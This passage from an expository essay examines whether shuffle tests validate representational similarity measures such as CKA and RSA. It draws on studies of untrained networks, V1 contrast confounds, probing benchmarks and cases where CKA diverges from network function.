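Schnaus and colleagues found a case like this in their shuffling experiment with images and text. They tried mutual nearest neighbours, CKA and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The last of these takes the distance between two stimuli in one system, subtracts the distance between the same two in the other, and adds up the squared differences over all pairs. As the shuffled fraction grew, the two similarity scores steadily fell and the Gromov-Wasserstein distance steadily rose.

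They then replaced the trained image network with a large vision transformer, using 20 sets of random weights. They also tried raw pixel values with no network. Both gave the same steady decline. Both scored lower than trained networks, and the random networks scored lowest.

Schnaus and colleagues explain that pictures of related things often have similar pixels, as when farm animals stand in green fields, and similar captions. Pixel distances therefore carry a little information about meaning. To see why random networks keep some of this information, they divided the distance between two images after the network by their distance before it. Most of these ratios were close to 1. A common scale factor doesn't change the CKA score, so the score is largely preserved when the ratio is nearly the same for every pair. The ratios did vary slightly, which explains why the random networks scored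 lower.

A falling curve shows that a score depends on the input, but that dependence may not involve anything the network has learned, so the untrained-network baseline matters.

Schnaus and colleagues take the decline as justification for using these measures. This is reasonable given their aim, which was to match images with text without any known pairs by searching for the order that scores best. A measure that ignored the pairing would be useless for that. But passing the test doesn't guarantee that the search will find the correct order. The curve averages over random shuffles, whereas the search succeeds only if the correct order scores better than every other one, and ten classes have 3.6 million orders. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the search matched 59% of classes correctly with mutual nearest neighbours, 63.5% with CKA and 69.5% with the Gromov-Wasserstein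 distance. Unless the search missed the best order, some wrong orders scored better than the right one.

Untrained networks can also score much lower than this. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, split the similarity structure of each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how closely each dimension matched its counterpart in every other model. They corrected for chance by shuffling the rows of the other model's table. These models' dimensions scored up to 0.54, while untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise all scored near the floor. The analysis used the last layer before the output, where training has usually moved the representation furthest from the pixels.

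In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) trained one network on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, trained another with random labels, which it could only memorise, and left a third untrained. The early layers of the first network had fairly high CKA with those of the other two. Yet the filters in the three networks looked completely different, and simple classifiers trained on the layers' responses showed that the layers were not equally useful.

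### Contrast in visual cortex

Several studies have reported that untrained networks match V1 at least as well as trained ones do. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, re-examined one such result from Leutenegger's own earlier work on the THINGS recordings and traced it to a choice of normalisation.

The earlier analysis used RSA based on correlations across voxels, which differ in their average response. If the researcher leaves these averages in, the dissimilarity between two images depends partly on how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which follows the image's contrast. Response strength dominated the untrained network's dissimilarities even more than the trained network's. In a second fMRI dataset, leaving the averages in gave the untrained network a score 0.116 higher than the trained network's, and its score was higher in all eight participants.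 When Leutenegger removed the effect of response strength from both dissimilarity matrices, the difference became −0.009. With regression, the trained network scored higher in both datasets.

A shuffle control can't settle this dispute. Contrast is a property of the image, so mismatching the images destroys any agreement about contrast, and the untrained network's score falls just as it would if the network had learned something. Leutenegger also built a baseline from only brightness and local contrast, and under regression it predicted V1 better than every network in both datasets. Leutenegger reports that 24 of 88 predictions fixed in advance failed, so the details need replication. Still, the success of such a simple baseline makes it hard to read a network's match with V1 as evidence of shared processing.

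### Tests based on what a network can do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed a more demanding standard, that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore changes that don't. They collected many versions of a representation and trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each. They took the version with the most accurate probe as the reference, then checked whether versions with less accurate probes were further from it according to the measure.

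In one experiment, researchers deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detected once the measured change exceeded the typical difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting weights. On intact data, a probe classified sentences as positive or negative with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

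| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA reacts so late because it weights each direction by its squared variance. Suppose ten directions each carry 9% of the variance and a hundred others carry 0.1% each. Deleting the hundred small ones removes a tenth of the variance, but CKA between the original and the reduced table is still

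$$\sqrt{\frac{10\times0.09^2}{10\times0.09^2+100\times0.001^2}}\approx0.999.$$

The Procrustes coefficient, which doesn't square the variances, drops to 0.95. A shuffle test would not reveal the loss of accuracy, because the reduced table still matches the original row by row and shuffling its rows would still lower CKA.

Projection-weighted CCA had the opposite fault, rating the seventh layers of two BERT copies as less alike than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. When Ding and colleagues varied the random seeds of both training stages, the copies differed in how well they handled difficult questions about numbers, but no measure had a rank correlation above 0.13 with those differences.

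The ReSi benchmark of Klabunde and colleagues extends this approach to six tests. Two compare similarity scores with differences in the models' behaviour. The other four use models or layers that should differ by design, such as networks trained on random labels or on data with a planted shortcut that reveals the answer. The table shows CKA's results for three example networks. The first two rows and the last are rank correlations. The other rows show how well CKA separates groups of models, where 1 means perfect separation.

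| What CKA should detect | Graph network | BERT | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 |
| Difference in individual predictions | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Training on random labels | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Training on altered copies of the inputs | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

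Across all models and tests, CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, and no measure was best everywhere. A measure that passes a shuffle test may therefore detect one functional difference and miss another, and we can't predict from the shuffle test which differences it will detect.

### Different scores for the same function

CKA can also change a great deal while a network's behaviour stays the same. Davari and colleagues took a trained network's responses to 10,000 images and fitted a linear classifier that was right about 91% of the time. They then moved the responses to all images in one class further away, in a direction that crossed none of the classifier's boundaries. CKA between the original and altered responses quickly fell towards zero, although the classifier still worked on both.

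Moving a single image far enough has a similar effect. From their formula, if that image originally evoked a response of average strength, CKA approaches

$$\frac{\sqrt{\beta}}{n-1},$$

where $\beta$ is the effective dimension of the original table and $n$ the number of images. This is exactly the shuffle baseline, because the outlier reduces the altered table's effective dimension to about 1. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 100, both are 0.001. The shuffle curve would be flat even though 9,999 rows of the two tables are identical.

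Davari and colleagues also retrained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. They could make all the layers similar or all dissimilar, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.5%. They also produced patterns shaped like a Christmas tree and a carrot. These manipulations were deliberate, and they say that many applications may never encounter them. But when they trained for high CKA between layers without specifying how to achieve it, the result was the same method, with part of one class moved away from the rest.

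More recent work shows that such differences can arise without any manipulation. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron responds to half the circle. Turning all four preferences by the same angle changes which stimuli evoke similar responses, even though a linear readout can recover the direction perfectly either way. If the preferences line up with four test directions, each direction drives one neuron and no two responses overlap. After a turn of 45 degrees, each direction drives two neurons, and neighbouring directions have a similarity of 0.5.

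CKA between these two codes is 0.82 for every order of the four stimuli, because the first code makes all the stimuli equally dissimilar to one another. A shuffle test would therefore produce a flat curve even though the two codes carry the same information.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in 1,000 autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Each learned to reconstruct 180 rotated versions of one handwritten character. CKA between two networks was lower the further apart their preferred angles were (correlation −0.91), while reconstruction error was almost uncorrelated with the angle (0.03). The effect should be small in wide layers. With four neurons, the similarity of two stimuli can vary by 0.5 depending on the angle, but with 16 equally broadly tuned neurons it varies by only 0.025. The codes are also equivalent only for tasks that treat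 all angles alike, which excludes tasks such as telling upright images from tilted ones.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) show in *Not all solutions are created equal* that deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, can compute different functions with the same representation or the same function with different representations. For example, two networks can have identical hidden layers but output weights of opposite sign, so that CKA between the hidden layers is 1 while every output is reversed. A network can also stretch part of its hidden layer and shrink the next weights to compensate, which changes CKA but not the outputs. Braun and colleagues find that good generalisation doesn't remove this freedom, but that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less of it and must use representations specific to the task.

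*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. As representational similarity approached 1, so did the probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy. The two results are compatible if "function" means what a newly fitted readout could extract, since identical hidden layers always give a readout the same information. But this finding applies only near perfect similarity, and biased CKA between networks and fMRI responses in the THINGS experiment was at most about 0.3. The paper also found that representations with low similarity often support equal accuracy.

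### Training for a higher score

If CKA measured shared processing, training a network to raise it should make representations agree on new data. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, tested this with EEG recordings from 19 people who imagined five kinds of movement. They trained a network to recognise the movements and added a loss term that rewarded high CKA between participants. They then used RSA on held-out data to measure how similarly the network arranged the five movements for different people.

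CKA within the training batches rose by about 0.04, while mean RSA on held-out data fell from 0.153 without the CKA term to 0.135 at its highest weight. This fall is weak evidence of harm, because mean RSA was 0.170 at the lowest weight and the three training runs without the term already had a standard deviation of 0.085. Raising CKA in training brought no reliable gain on held-out data, at least for this network and these participants. Training on CKA can still be useful. Dapello and colleagues found that networks trained to match monkey recordings also behaved more like people.

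Notaro and colleagues also simulated twelve participants, each with six classes, whose arrangements of the classes had a true agreement of 0.30. A flexible alignment method that reshaped each participant's data to fit a common template raised the measured agreement from 0.46 to 0.84. This inflated score still depends on comparing the same classes, so shuffling the classes in each participant's matrix would bring it down to about zero. The shuffle would confirm that there is agreement but would not show that the alignment method had inflated it.

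### What the shuffle test can do that functional tests can't

These cases count against the second step of the argument. A researcher who uses the shuffle test only as a necessary condition does not take that step, and rejects any measure whose score does not change when the stimuli are shuffled with a positive control.

The test is also easy to run, because it needs only the two tables that the researcher already has and no agreed answer about how similar the systems really are. Ding and colleagues needed up to 100 trained copies of a network for a single test, and Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of five models for each condition. Tests that depend on such training can't be applied to brains, since researchers can't retrain a person's visual cortex on random labels.

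Functional tests can also miss the fault that shuffling reveals. Ding and colleagues' tests and the ReSi benchmark evaluate a measure by how it ranks pairs of representations, so adding 0.2 to every CKA score would leave all the ReSi results in the table above unchanged. A measure could therefore do well on the benchmark and still give unrelated systems a score of 0.2.

Magnitude difference, one of the ReSi measures, compares the lengths of the two networks' average responses, so like the sliced Wasserstein distance, it doesn't use the pairing of stimuli. It still perfectly separated ResNet-18 models trained on different proportions of random labels, as CKA did. That makes it useful for detecting this kind of training, but it doesn't measure whether two networks respond alike to the same image. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a small set of probes may not capture every difference between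 representations. In their experiments, models with similar accuracy on familiar data often differed widely on unfamiliar data.

Leutenegger's regression analysis shows why a researcher may need a shuffle even when zero seems the obvious chance level. A model that always predicted the average response had a mean correlation of −0.092 with V1, because the average came from the training images and tended to be too high when the test responses were low and too low when they were high. With shuffled images, the upper end of the chance range was between −0.062 and −0.037, so a score of −0.02 would have been above chance, although it looks like a failure. The networks' real scores exceeded the chance range in two of the three THINGS participants.
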